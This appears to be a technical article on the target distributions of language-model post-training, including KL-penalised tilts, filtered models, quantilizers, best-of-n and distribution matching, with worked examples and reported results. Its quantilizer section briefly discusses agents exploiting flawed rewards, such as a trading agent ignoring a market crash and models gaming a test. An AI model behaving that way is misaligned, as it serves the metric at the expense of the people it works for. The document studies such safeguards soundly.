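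One argument for KL divergence is that requirements can be added in stages, in any order, without changing the final distribution. Khalifa and colleagues prove that if a team first finds the closest distribution with 50% women, and then the distribution closest to that one with both 50% women and 40% scientists, it gets the same distribution as if it had imposed both requirements at once.

The invariance proof doesn't depend on KL divergence, so it holds for any measure of closeness that doesn't involve the scores. But different measures can give different targets. With KL(π_ref, policy), the closest distribution with a mean score of 2.08 assigns 52% to D and 14% to A, compared with 43% and 9% under the usual direction, KL(policy, π_ref).

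For a pass rate, the closest distribution that reaches the required rate is the same under KL divergence in either direction and under most other standard measures. It scales the probabilities of all passing responses up by one factor and those of all failing responses down by another, because changing the relative probabilities within either group only adds divergence. For a graded score, the required mean doesn't determine how much probability each level of quality gets, so the closest distribution depends on the measure.

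## Targets that do not use the reward's scale

A moment constraint gives the same target when the reward's unit changes, but squaring the scores changes the target. Two kinds of target are unchanged by any monotone transformation of the reward. The filtered model keeps only the responses that pass a check, while rank-based targets depend only on how a response ranks among the reference model's own responses. An engineer still has to choose a setting such as a pass mark, a percentage or a number of samples.

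### Keeping only what passes

The filtered model is the reference model conditioned on passing a yes-or-no check. If the reference model passes at rate p_ref, the filtered model gives each passing response the probability

π_ref(y) / p_ref

and each failing response zero. We can sample from it by drawing from the reference model until something passes, which takes 1/p_ref draws on average. The formula contains no temperature, and it doesn't matter whether a pass scores 1 or 100.

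Of all the distributions whose samples always pass the filter, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model, by the same Pythagorean argument as for moment constraints. Its divergence from the reference model is log(1/p_ref), where p_ref is the probability that a sample from the reference model passes.

Dymetman proves that the tilt with a pass-or-fail reward approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero. For every passing response, the filtered probability divided by the tilted probability is the same number, one over the tilt's pass rate. The forward KL is the logarithm of that number:

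KL(filtered model, p_β) = log( 1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · e^(−1/β) ).

For a pass rate of 10%, this is 1.46 nats at β = 1, 0.059 at β = 0.2 and 0.0004 at β = 0.1.

The reverse KL, KL(p_β, filtered model), is infinite at every positive β because the tilt gives failing responses some probability and the filtered model gives them none. It is infinite at β = 0.1, where the tilt fails about four times in 10,000, and at β = 0.01, where the tilt would practically never fail. Ordinary language models also give every string some probability, so reverse KL to the filtered model can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains toward the filtered model with other divergences.

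Setting β to zero makes all policies that always pass equally good, whereas letting β approach zero singles out the filtered model. For any other policy, the filtered model scores higher on the penalised objective once β is small enough, because the other policy either sometimes fails or is further from the reference model.

### Where to put the cut-off

The limit includes varied responses only because all passing responses tie for the top score. Dymetman extends the result to any bounded reward, provided some response attains the maximum. The tilt approaches the reference model conditioned on having that maximum score. Among responses A to D, only D has the top score of 3, so the limit is D alone. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so its limit is usually a single response too.

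A tiny bonus can break the ties. In the earlier pair of correct solutions, one was 15 times as likely as the other. Suppose an engineer adds 0.001 to the reward of the rarer one because it is shorter. At β = 0.01, the bonus multiplies the rarer solution's odds by 1.1. At β = 0.0001, it multiplies them by 22,000, and the rarer solution gets nearly all the probability. The filtered model keeps the ratio at 15 to 1 because both solutions are still correct.

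To build a filtered model from a graded score, someone has to decide which scores count as passing.

| Minimum score | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

If we square both the scores and the cut-off, the same responses pass. But we still have to choose the cut-off, just as we had to choose the temperature, and raising it from 2 to 3 leaves only D. A cut-off also ignores differences between the scores that pass. With a minimum of 2, C stays twice as likely as D even though D scores higher. An exponential tilt reaches the same average score of 2.33 with a smaller divergence, 0.82 nats.

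Some tasks have a natural cut-off. A proof is either valid or invalid, and a program that fails one test in a hundred may be useless. A reward-model score of 2 has no such meaning, and neither did a required mean of 2.08. A team could instead set the cut-off as a share of the reference model's responses, such as the top 30% by reward.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposed a target of this kind for agents in general. Her q-quantilizer ranks actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the worry behind it, which was that a utility function might leave something out. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might not care whether it causes a crash.

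With the reference model as the base, q = 0.3 gives the filtered model with a minimum score of 2. At q = 0.2 the boundary falls inside C, so the target includes all of D's probability and half of C's, and C and D each get 50%.

As with any exact conditional, a top-q quantilizer makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model. If each response has a nonnegative cost, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference model's, even if the cost is unknown. For example, a failure with probability one in a million under the reference model has probability at most one in 100,000 under a top-10% quantilizer.

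The forum post *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's argument that quantilization gives the best available guarantee. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, its worst case is worse, because all the hidden cost might lie in that action. Among strategies within this limit, the one with the highest expected utility makes the top actions 1/q times as likely and gives the others zero probability.

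The best value of q depends on the hidden cost. If that cost averages k points under the reference model, a quantilizer guarantees its average score minus k/q. For the four responses, the best choice is the top 10% if k is 0.05, the top 30% if k is 0.2, and the top 60% if k is 0.5. So q can have a correct value, but finding it requires stating the hidden cost in points of score, the unit that ranking was supposed to remove.

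The guarantee also assumes that actions can turn out worse than their scores but never better. The post shows that if actions can be arbitrarily better or worse than their scores, only imitating the base distribution keeps any lower bound. A commenter compared quantilizing to paying teachers based on whether their students reach a threshold, which good teachers could meet without teaching to the test. The reply was that nothing guarantees limited cheating if all the teachers already exploit the test as far as they can. The same problem arises if the reference model has already learned to exploit the reward.

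MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely. The same compounding can happen in a language model if we rank individual tokens instead of whole responses.

### The best of n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. It scores strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two responses share a score, y itself wins with probability

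F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

For n = 4, A wins with probability 0.4⁴, or 0.03, and B with probability 0.7⁴ − 0.4⁴, or 0.21. C gets 0.9⁴ − 0.7⁴, or 0.42, and D gets the remaining 0.34.

The formula uses the rewards only through F and F⁻, which depend only on the order of the responses' scores. Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward therefore leaves the target unchanged. For example, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3,000 give the same four probabilities as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Majority voting among annotators changes the target only if it changes the order. The reward scale can also differ between prompts without affecting the target, because responses are compared only with others to the same prompt.

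Best-of-n is also the exact distribution of a response from the reference model, given that it has a higher reward than n − 1 others drawn independently from the same model. This condition doesn't involve a temperature. If individual responses are rare, a response y meets it with probability F(y)^(n−1), where F(y) is the probability that y beats a single draw. The target is therefore the reference model tilted by the reward log F with strength n − 1.

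The divergence from the reference model has a bound that depends only on n:

KL(best-of-n, π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, suppose each response is so rare that ranks are effectively continuous. The rank u of a reference response, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is then uniformly distributed. The winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over winners. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives the formula. A response with appreciable probability covers an interval of ranks, and merging those ranks into one outcome cannot raise the KL divergence, so in general the formula is an upper bound.

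| n | A | B | C | D | Actual KL, in nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 16 | under 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 1.68 | 1.84 |
| 64 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

Many papers had used the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues refute this with a model with two equally likely outputs. Its divergence can't exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the same response rarely comes up twice.

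At n = 4, best-of-n has an average score of 2.08, about the same as the tilt at β = 1, but its divergence is slightly higher, at 0.59 nats compared with 0.54. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n comes close to the best trade-off between reward and divergence as responses get longer. In such cases, ignoring the gaps between scores loses little reward for a given divergence.

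With a pass-or-fail check and random tie-breaking, best-of-n passes with probability 1 − (1 − p_ref)ⁿ, where p_ref is the reference model's pass rate. It keeps the relative probabilities of passing responses, so it approaches the filtered model as n grows. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, best-of-n needs 22 draws to pass at least 90% of the time.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that combines best-of-n with the exponential tilt. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with a temperature that controls how strongly it favours high scores. The method becomes best-of-n as the temperature goes to zero, and the exponential tilt as n grows. At any positive temperature, the resulting distribution depends on the reward's scale.

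### Training toward best-of-n

Best-of-n multiplies the compute needed for each answer by n, so several teams have trained a single model to imitate it. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) minimises the reverse KL to the best-of-n distribution. It estimates F once per prompt by scoring a batch of reference responses. After that, n appears only in the training objective, so raising it requires no further samples. The batch size limits the precision of the estimate, however, and 200 responses are too few to distinguish the top 0.1% from the top 0.4%.

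They first trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, comparing methods at many strengths. Of the trained models that no other model beat on both win rate and divergence, half came from their method, 42% from DPO and 4% from PPO with the ordinary penalised objective. When they used average reward instead of win rate, half again came from their method, 33% from PPO and 10% from DPO. On summarisation, they compared their method with n = 100 to PPO with β = 0.05. Their method was clearly better when the trained models sampled text at low temperatures, and the two were about equal at high temperatures. Best-of-n sampling itself still beat every trained model.

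*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of this training can at best match best-of-n from the starting model. Some methods therefore repeat it. If each round matched best-of-4 exactly, two rounds would give best-of-16, since the best of four winners is the best of all 16 draws. The target then depends on the number of rounds as well as n, just as it depends on the number of resets when a pipeline repeatedly resets the reference model for an exponential tilt.

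### Using the rank as the reward

Another option is to keep the exponential tilt but replace each score with its rank. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, call their method QRPO. A response's reward is the fraction of reference responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, this fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference model, whatever the original scores were. The normalising constant is then the average of e^(u/β) over a uniform u:

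Z = β( e^(1/β) − 1 ).

By one calculation, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples when scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1. Z is known in QRPO, so the method can compute a target probability for each response separately and train by ordinary regression. At β = 0.1, the target raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers the probability of the rest.

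The team notes that this makes values of β comparable across tasks, unlike with raw scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that for uniformly distributed rewards, the divergence depends only on β. It is 1.30 nats at β = 0.1 and 3.6 nats at β = 0.01. A reward model that ranks responses wrongly therefore moves the policy as far as a perfect one, but toward worse responses. Errors among the top-ranked responses cause most of the harm, since at β = 0.1 the top tenth of responses gets 63% of the target probability.

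In the QRPO experiments, the team trained 225 models with each of four methods. The table gives some results for Llama 8B. The chat columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat quality, after training on each of two datasets. The last column shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Method | Chat, Magpie-Air | Chat, UltraFeedback | Code |
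|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1% | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 32.7% |

On Mistral 7B, QRPO and its best rival had nearly the same chat results. The most relevant comparison is with REBEL, which fits the differences between raw scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking because REBEL trains on pairs and QRPO on single responses. The estimated ranks were also very coarse. The best chat models used one reference response per prompt on the first dataset, which allows only a rank of 0 or 1, and three on the second. These results support QRPO as a training method, but they are weak evidence on whether the exact quantile target is a good one.

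Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, add a second setting, k. Instead of the average rank of one response, their objective uses the average of the best rank among k responses. The optimum multiplies reference probabilities by

C + w(y)^k / β,

where w rises from 0 to 1 with the response's rank, and C makes the probabilities sum to one. At k = 1 this is the exponential tilt of the rank. At β = 0.1 the lowest-ranked responses then keep 0.05% of their reference probability, but at k = 4 they keep 51%. The largest multiplier barely changes, from 10.0 to 10.5.

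They tested this on programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the original reward. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with k = 1 usually gave the largest gain on a single attempt at hard problems, but the untrained model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Models trained with k = 2 or 4 did slightly worse than the k = 1 model on the first attempt but better when allowed many. The formula assumes that ties are rare, but programs often pass the same number of tests, so it was only an approximation in this experiment.

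### What ranks leave out

Ranks don't show how much better one response is than another. *RRC* (2026), which builds rewards from rankings, requires that better responses get higher rewards and that differences in reward be proportional to differences in quality. Ranks meet the first requirement but generally not the second.

If A to D scored 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, best-of-4 would still move 0.59 nats from the reference model for a gain of about 0.01 points, whereas the tilt at β = 1 would hardly move. If D instead scored 30 because it was the only answer that worked, best-of-4 would still favour C.

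Losing the gaps between rewards matters most when they mean something outside the reward model, as with money earned. Discarding Bradley-Terry gaps seems to me a small loss, since in the medical example the gap was ten times as large for a typo as for a dangerous dose. Using ranks also limits the harm from very large reward errors. Best-of-n can't make an overrated response more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, so its target distribution exists even for heavy-tailed scores, for which the exponential tilt has no target distribution.

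A harder problem is that a rank compares a response only with what the reference model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1% of the top tenth of its responses are correct, and best-of-10 has about the same success rate. The filtered model would always be correct. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) ranks responses within each group sampled during training and converts the ranks to values from a normal distribution. In a group of eight without ties, the best response always gets 1.53, however good or bad it is.

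Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge in the QRPO paper that ranks become less informative once the policy is much better than the reference model, because almost everything the policy writes ranks near the top. They suggest updating the reference model and ranking again.

### Choosing n, the quantile or the cut-off

If ties are rare, a given rank-based setting has the same effect on every prompt and with every reward model. The table compares three settings that each make a response at most about ten times as likely as it is under the reference model. The average rank is the average share of reference responses that the new model's response scores higher than.

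| Target | Average rank | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| Best of 10 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| Rank as reward, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The quantilizer has the highest average rank for a given limit on how much likelier any response can become. It does worse than best-of-n for a given KL divergence. With 1.40 nats, it could keep the top 25% of responses, for an average rank of 0.88. Someone who fears rare disasters might therefore prefer a quantilizer, while someone who wants to stay close to the reference model on average might prefer best-of-n.

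The best transformation of the rank also depends on how people will use the model. *InfAlign* (2024) finds that when users take one response, tilting by the rank itself gives the best win rate for a given divergence, and the logarithm of the rank is almost as good. When users take the best of four responses, both are worse than a reward that grows exponentially with the rank u, such as e^(10u).

None of this determines n, q or β. With a reliable check, a cut-off can determine them for each prompt. To reach a 90% pass rate, a best-of-n target needs n = 4 if the model already passes half the time, and n of about 2,300 if it passes once in 1,000 attempts.

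## Whether matching a distribution removes the arbitrary setting

Cut-offs and ranks remove the reward's scale from the target, but someone still has to set a strength. Several recent papers propose a different approach. They attribute collapsed models to reward maximisation, which they call mode-seeking, and propose training the policy to match a whole distribution of good answers instead.

KL-penalised training already matches a distribution, the exponential tilt, so it differs less from distribution-matching methods than it may seem. A new matching method can change the target, change the divergence that measures how far the policy is from the target, or train better towards the same target.

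### FlowRL and the reward exponent

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from generative flow networks (GFlowNets). A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule piece by piece, and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. Users often raise the reward R to a power b first. If one molecule has twice the reward of another, it should appear twice as often when b is 1 and 1,024 times as often when b is 10. The reward's unit cancels from these ratios, but b still sets how strongly the distribution favors high rewards. Sampling in proportion to R^b is the same as tilting a uniform distribution by the score log R with strength b.

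FlowRL applies this to language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. For each prompt it samples eight responses and standardises their rewards within the group, as GRPO does. It then minimises

( log Z + log π(y) − β·r̂(y) − log π_ref(y) )²,

where r̂ is the standardised reward and a small network learns log Z from the prompt. The loss is zero for every response only if

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( β·r̂(y) ) / Z.

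FlowRL's target is again the exponential tilt. Its β multiplies the reward, so β is a tilt strength, not a temperature. Zhu and colleagues also prove that their loss has the same expected gradient as reverse KL to this target, so FlowRL doesn't change the divergence either.

They set β to 15, a value from earlier GFlowNet work, and it gave the best results of the values they tried in their ablation. When half of a prompt's responses pass, the standardised rewards for passing and failing are 2 apart, so a β of 15 multiplies the odds of passing by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. At a pass rate of 90%, the gap is 3.3 and the factor is e⁵⁰. The target is sharp, and as with GRPO, it changes when the policy improves.

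The method as trained has an even sharper formal target. Responses could be 8,000 tokens long, and summing that many log-probabilities made the gradients explode. The team therefore divided both log-probabilities by the response's length, but not the reward term. Zero loss now requires the average log-ratio per token to equal β·r̂ − log Z. For two 1,000-token responses with standardised rewards 2 apart, the odds factor becomes e³⁰⁰⁰⁰. No training run gets close to this, so β = 15 is a poor guide to how strongly the finished model is tilted.

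FlowRL outperformed GRPO and PPO in the team's tests. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 35.6% of problems with FlowRL, 32.5% with GRPO and 32.0% with PPO. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 48.4% with FlowRL, 38.3% with GRPO and 43.3% with PPO. When a language model rated the variety of solutions, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. But the baselines followed a software library's standard recipes, so the comparison doesn't show how a penalised baseline with the same tilt strength would have done. FlowRL also reuses responses from a slightly older policy and reweights them to compensate. Without that reweighting, its 7B average fell to 26.7%, well below GRPO's.

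### Probability in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet with an exponent of 1 has no strength setting, and neither does the reward-proportional target of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The paper starts from the way a policy's logits change during training. If the policy chooses outcome i with probability p_i, plain reward maximisation raises that outcome's logit at the rate

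p_i · (r_i − average reward).

Common outcomes gain probability faster than equally good rare ones as long as worse outcomes keep the average reward down, as in Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO. They call the resulting collapse inevitable, but under a KL penalty, equally good outcomes can keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

Dividing each reward by p_i before the update, which the paper calls inverse probability scaling, changes the rate to

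r_i − p_i · (sum of all rewards),

and it reaches zero when p_i equals the outcome's share of the total reward. That share doesn't depend on the reward's unit, but it does depend on the zero point, as the scores of responses A to D show.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
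| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An exponential tilt at a fixed temperature does the opposite, changing in the second row and staying the same in the others. If we subtract 1 from the original scores, the proportional target doesn't exist, because A would need a negative probability. The paper therefore assumes that rewards are never negative. Bradley-Terry scores can't meaningfully meet that condition, because preference data don't determine their zero point.

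Adding even a small constant to the reward matters when there are many bad outcomes. Suppose one correct outcome scores 1 and 1,000 wrong ones score 0. The correct outcome gets all the probability. If all of them follow the required format and get a bonus of 0.1 for it, the correct outcome scores 1.1, the wrong ones total 100, and the correct outcome's share falls to 1.1%. In the paper's test on a grid of cells, the background reward is 0.1 and the highest peaks have a reward of 2.6, so a peak cell should come up 26 times as often as a background cell. Adding 1 to every reward would reduce that ratio to 3.3.

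The paper's drug-discovery experiment shows how converting raw scores into rewards can reintroduce a strength setting. Docking software estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and more negative scores mean tighter binding. The team mapped the scores to values between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, multiplied the result by three other measures and took the fourth root. If the other measures are equal, a molecule with a docking score of −16 gets 1.5 times the reward of one that scores 0. Doubling the steepness of the curve would raise the ratio to 2.4. The team had to choose that steepness, and it has much the same effect as a reward exponent.

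Zero has a natural meaning when answers are either valid or invalid. The paper's strongest results come from tasks of this kind, in which a 4-billion-parameter model has to find as many valid answers as possible, such as all the causal graphs consistent with some observations. The table shows what percentage of the valid answers each trained model's samples included.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
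|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

Although FlowRL matches a distribution, it did no better than GRPO overall. This is consistent with its target, which leaves equally valid answers at their reference odds. Inverse probability scaling also works with outcomes rather than strings, so an answer gets no extra probability for having many wordings. In one small test, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another with the same reward. GRPO eventually reached only the first goal, while the scaled version kept reaching both.

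This requires a way to recognise when two responses have the same outcome, and an estimate of p_i, which the method gets by counting outcomes within each sampled group. To stop rare outcomes from causing huge updates, it never divides by less than a floor ε. On the causal-graph task, the share of answers found ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and ε, with no steady trend in either. At ε = 0.2, the share was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

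### When the policy can't reach the target

GX-Chen and colleagues pointed out that reverse and forward KL have the same optimum when the policy can represent the target exactly. The same is true of any other proper divergence. The choice of divergence can therefore matter only under misspecification, when the network can't represent the target, or when training stops short of the optimum. The usual argument for distribution matching is that reverse KL makes a policy settle on part of the target whereas forward KL makes it cover everything, so it can apply only in those two cases.

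Dymetman shows how misspecification could cause problems at low temperatures. The difference between two policies' reverse KL to the tilt is the difference in their divergences from the reference model minus λ times the difference in their pass rates. In one example, three of five possible responses pass. One policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the passing responses in nearly their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the probability. Their divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. Once λ exceeds about 16, the second policy's 0.05 advantage in pass rate outweighs its extra 0.78 nats of divergence. The filtered model would beat both, but that doesn't help if the policy can't represent it.

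A slightly larger experiment tests whether training goes this way. Each response is three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match pass the filter, and the reference model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It can't use the first token when choosing the last, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. With only 27 sequences, Dymetman could calculate every gradient exactly, without sampling noise.

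| Tilt strength λ | Entropy, in nats | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest widely spread |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives nearly half its probability to the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. Bigram models can come much closer to it than the collapsed policy does. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of responses. At high λ, the collapsed policy's total variation from the filtered model is about 0.67, compared with 0.37 for the best bigram policy found by a direct search. The forward KL is 6.3 nats for the collapsed policy and 1.02 nats for the best bigram policy. Eight randomly generated reference models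 all gave the same pattern.

But the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the reference model. Because the filtered model never fails, the total variation between the two is at least 0.61. By that measure, the bigram policy is barely closer to the filtered model than the collapsed policy is. It covers the passing sequences by also covering most of the failing ones, and few people would choose it for a task where correctness matters.

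Collapsing to one sequence also doesn't maximise the penalised objective, even among bigram models. A bigram policy that always passes can produce at most three sequences, since each middle token has to determine the last token and therefore the first. One such policy gives 000, 111 and 222 in proportion to their reference probabilities. It is closer to the reference model than a policy that always gives 000, which also passes every time, so it scores higher on the objective at every temperature. Misspecification can explain the drop from nine sequences to three, but the drop from three to one must come from gradient ascent failing to reach the best policy.

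Dymetman also reports that gradient ascent at high λ collapsed even when the policy could look at both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model. Starting from a policy trained at moderate λ substantially reduced the problem. Dymetman calls the link between low temperatures and collapse under misspecification "a qualitative prediction", not a guarantee. The toy case also doesn't show how misspecified a real language model is. A real model can look back at all its earlier tokens, but Dymetman cites a proof that, for some simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered distribution.

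### Training on the ratio between target and policy

To minimise forward KL, we seem to need samples from the target, which we usually can't draw. The distributional policy gradient avoids this by sampling from the policy and reweighting. For each sampled response it computes

p(y) / π(y) − 1,

where p is the target, and uses the result in place of a reward. A response that the policy gives less often than it should gets a positive value and becomes more likely. At the target all the values are zero and training stops. Khalifa and colleagues trained their biography model this way. Reward maximisation works differently, because a correct answer earns the same reward however common it already is.

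Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extend the method to a whole family of divergences. An f-divergence has the form

Σ p(y) · f( π(y) / p(y) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. The training signal is minus the slope of f at π(y)/p(y), so changing the divergence changes one line of the algorithm. Go and colleagues found no divergence that was best for every purpose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the policy and the target from an even mixture of the two, often beat forward KL by a wide margin. The differences persisted in larger models.

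Kruszewski and colleagues apply this to the filtered model, using a family called α-divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Their training signal is

( p(y) / π(y) )^(1−α) − 1.

Of the two correct solutions from earlier, one is 15 times as likely as the other under the reference model, so the filtered model gives them probabilities of 93.75% and 6.25%. The current policy might produce the common solution 80% of the time, the rare one 1%, and a wrong answer the other 19%.

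| Response | Filtered model | Policy | Signal at α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common solution | 93.75% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Rare solution | 6.25% | 1% | 5.25 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 19% | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0 the rare solution gets by far the strongest push. At α = 0.999 the method treats the two solutions almost alike and mainly distinguishes passing from failing, as plain reward maximisation does. No value in the table depends on how many points a pass is worth.

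The divergence shifts in the same way. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that it splits into a penalty for the policy's failures and a term for how unevenly it covers the passing responses. As α approaches 1, the failure penalty grows without limit while the coverage term stays finite. In their example, the target gives each of two valid answers a 50% probability. One policy gives them 33% each, another gives them 80% and 10%, and both fail the rest of the time. At α = 0 the even policy is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.42 against 0.57. At α = 0.5 the other policy is closer, with 0.58 against 0.75. Choosing α therefore means deciding how many failures to accept for more even coverage.

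### Proofs in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote Lean proofs on about 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. Each of the 200 training steps used four attempts at each of 128 problems. The filtered model's formula needs the reference model's pass rate on each problem, which they estimated from the same four attempts. Using 128 separate attempts for the estimate gave no clear improvement.

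The evaluation used 256 sampled proofs for each of 200 held-out problems. Precision is the percentage of attempts that succeed, and coverage is the percentage of problems with at least one success in 256 attempts.

| Training | Precision | Coverage | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 |
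| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 165 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 |

Compared with the untrained model, GRPO without a penalty raised precision by almost 15 points but solved 11 fewer of the 200 test problems. On one problem that the team examined closely, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Training with α = 0.25 solved 15 more problems than GRPO, but with precision 8 points lower. That was only four more problems than the untrained model solved, a small lead for a test of this size. The proofs also became less varied as α rose, both in their steps and in the earlier theorems they relied on.

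So α is a new setting that trades precision against coverage. Unlike β, it has no reward unit, which is an advantage, and the filtered model remains the stated target whatever the value of α. But someone still has to choose between covering 177 problems at 62% precision and 165 at 72%, and the theory gives no basis for that choice. A team with a reliable checker that can make many attempts might want the higher coverage, while a user who sees one answer would want the higher precision. The effect of α is also uneven across its range, since coverage was about the same at α = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and more than half of the total gain in precision came above 0.75.

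Older settings can produce a similar trade-off. GRPO with a KL penalty was close to α = 0.25 on both measures, and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs was within a point of α = 0.9. The KL-penalised run counts against the view that reverse KL itself destroys variety, because the penalty is a reverse KL and the trained model kept all of the untrained model's coverage.

None of these models is near the filtered model, which never writes a wrong proof. At α = 0.25, 38% of attempts still failed. Every α below 1 would have given the same result if the network could represent the filtered model and training had finished. The results differed, so the network could not represent that model, training was unfinished, or both. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to separate these two explanations, but leave that for later work. They also had to cap the training signal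 at 10 because training with small α was otherwise unstable. The cap limits how hard training can push towards proofs that the policy has almost stopped writing. The evidence so far comes from one model and one kind of task.

### Adding a matching term to reward maximisation

Two other methods keep the usual reward objective and add a second term meant to preserve variety. One is distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), from *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). For each group of sampled responses, DMPO forms a target proportional to exp(reward/temperature) over that group alone. It forms a second distribution over the group from the policy's log-probabilities and penalises the squared difference between the two. It uses the squared difference in place of forward KL, whose gradient can become extremely large. An engineer has to choose the penalty's weight as well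 as the temperature. The team found that temperatures of 0.8 to 1.2 and weights of 0.3 to 0.7 worked best.

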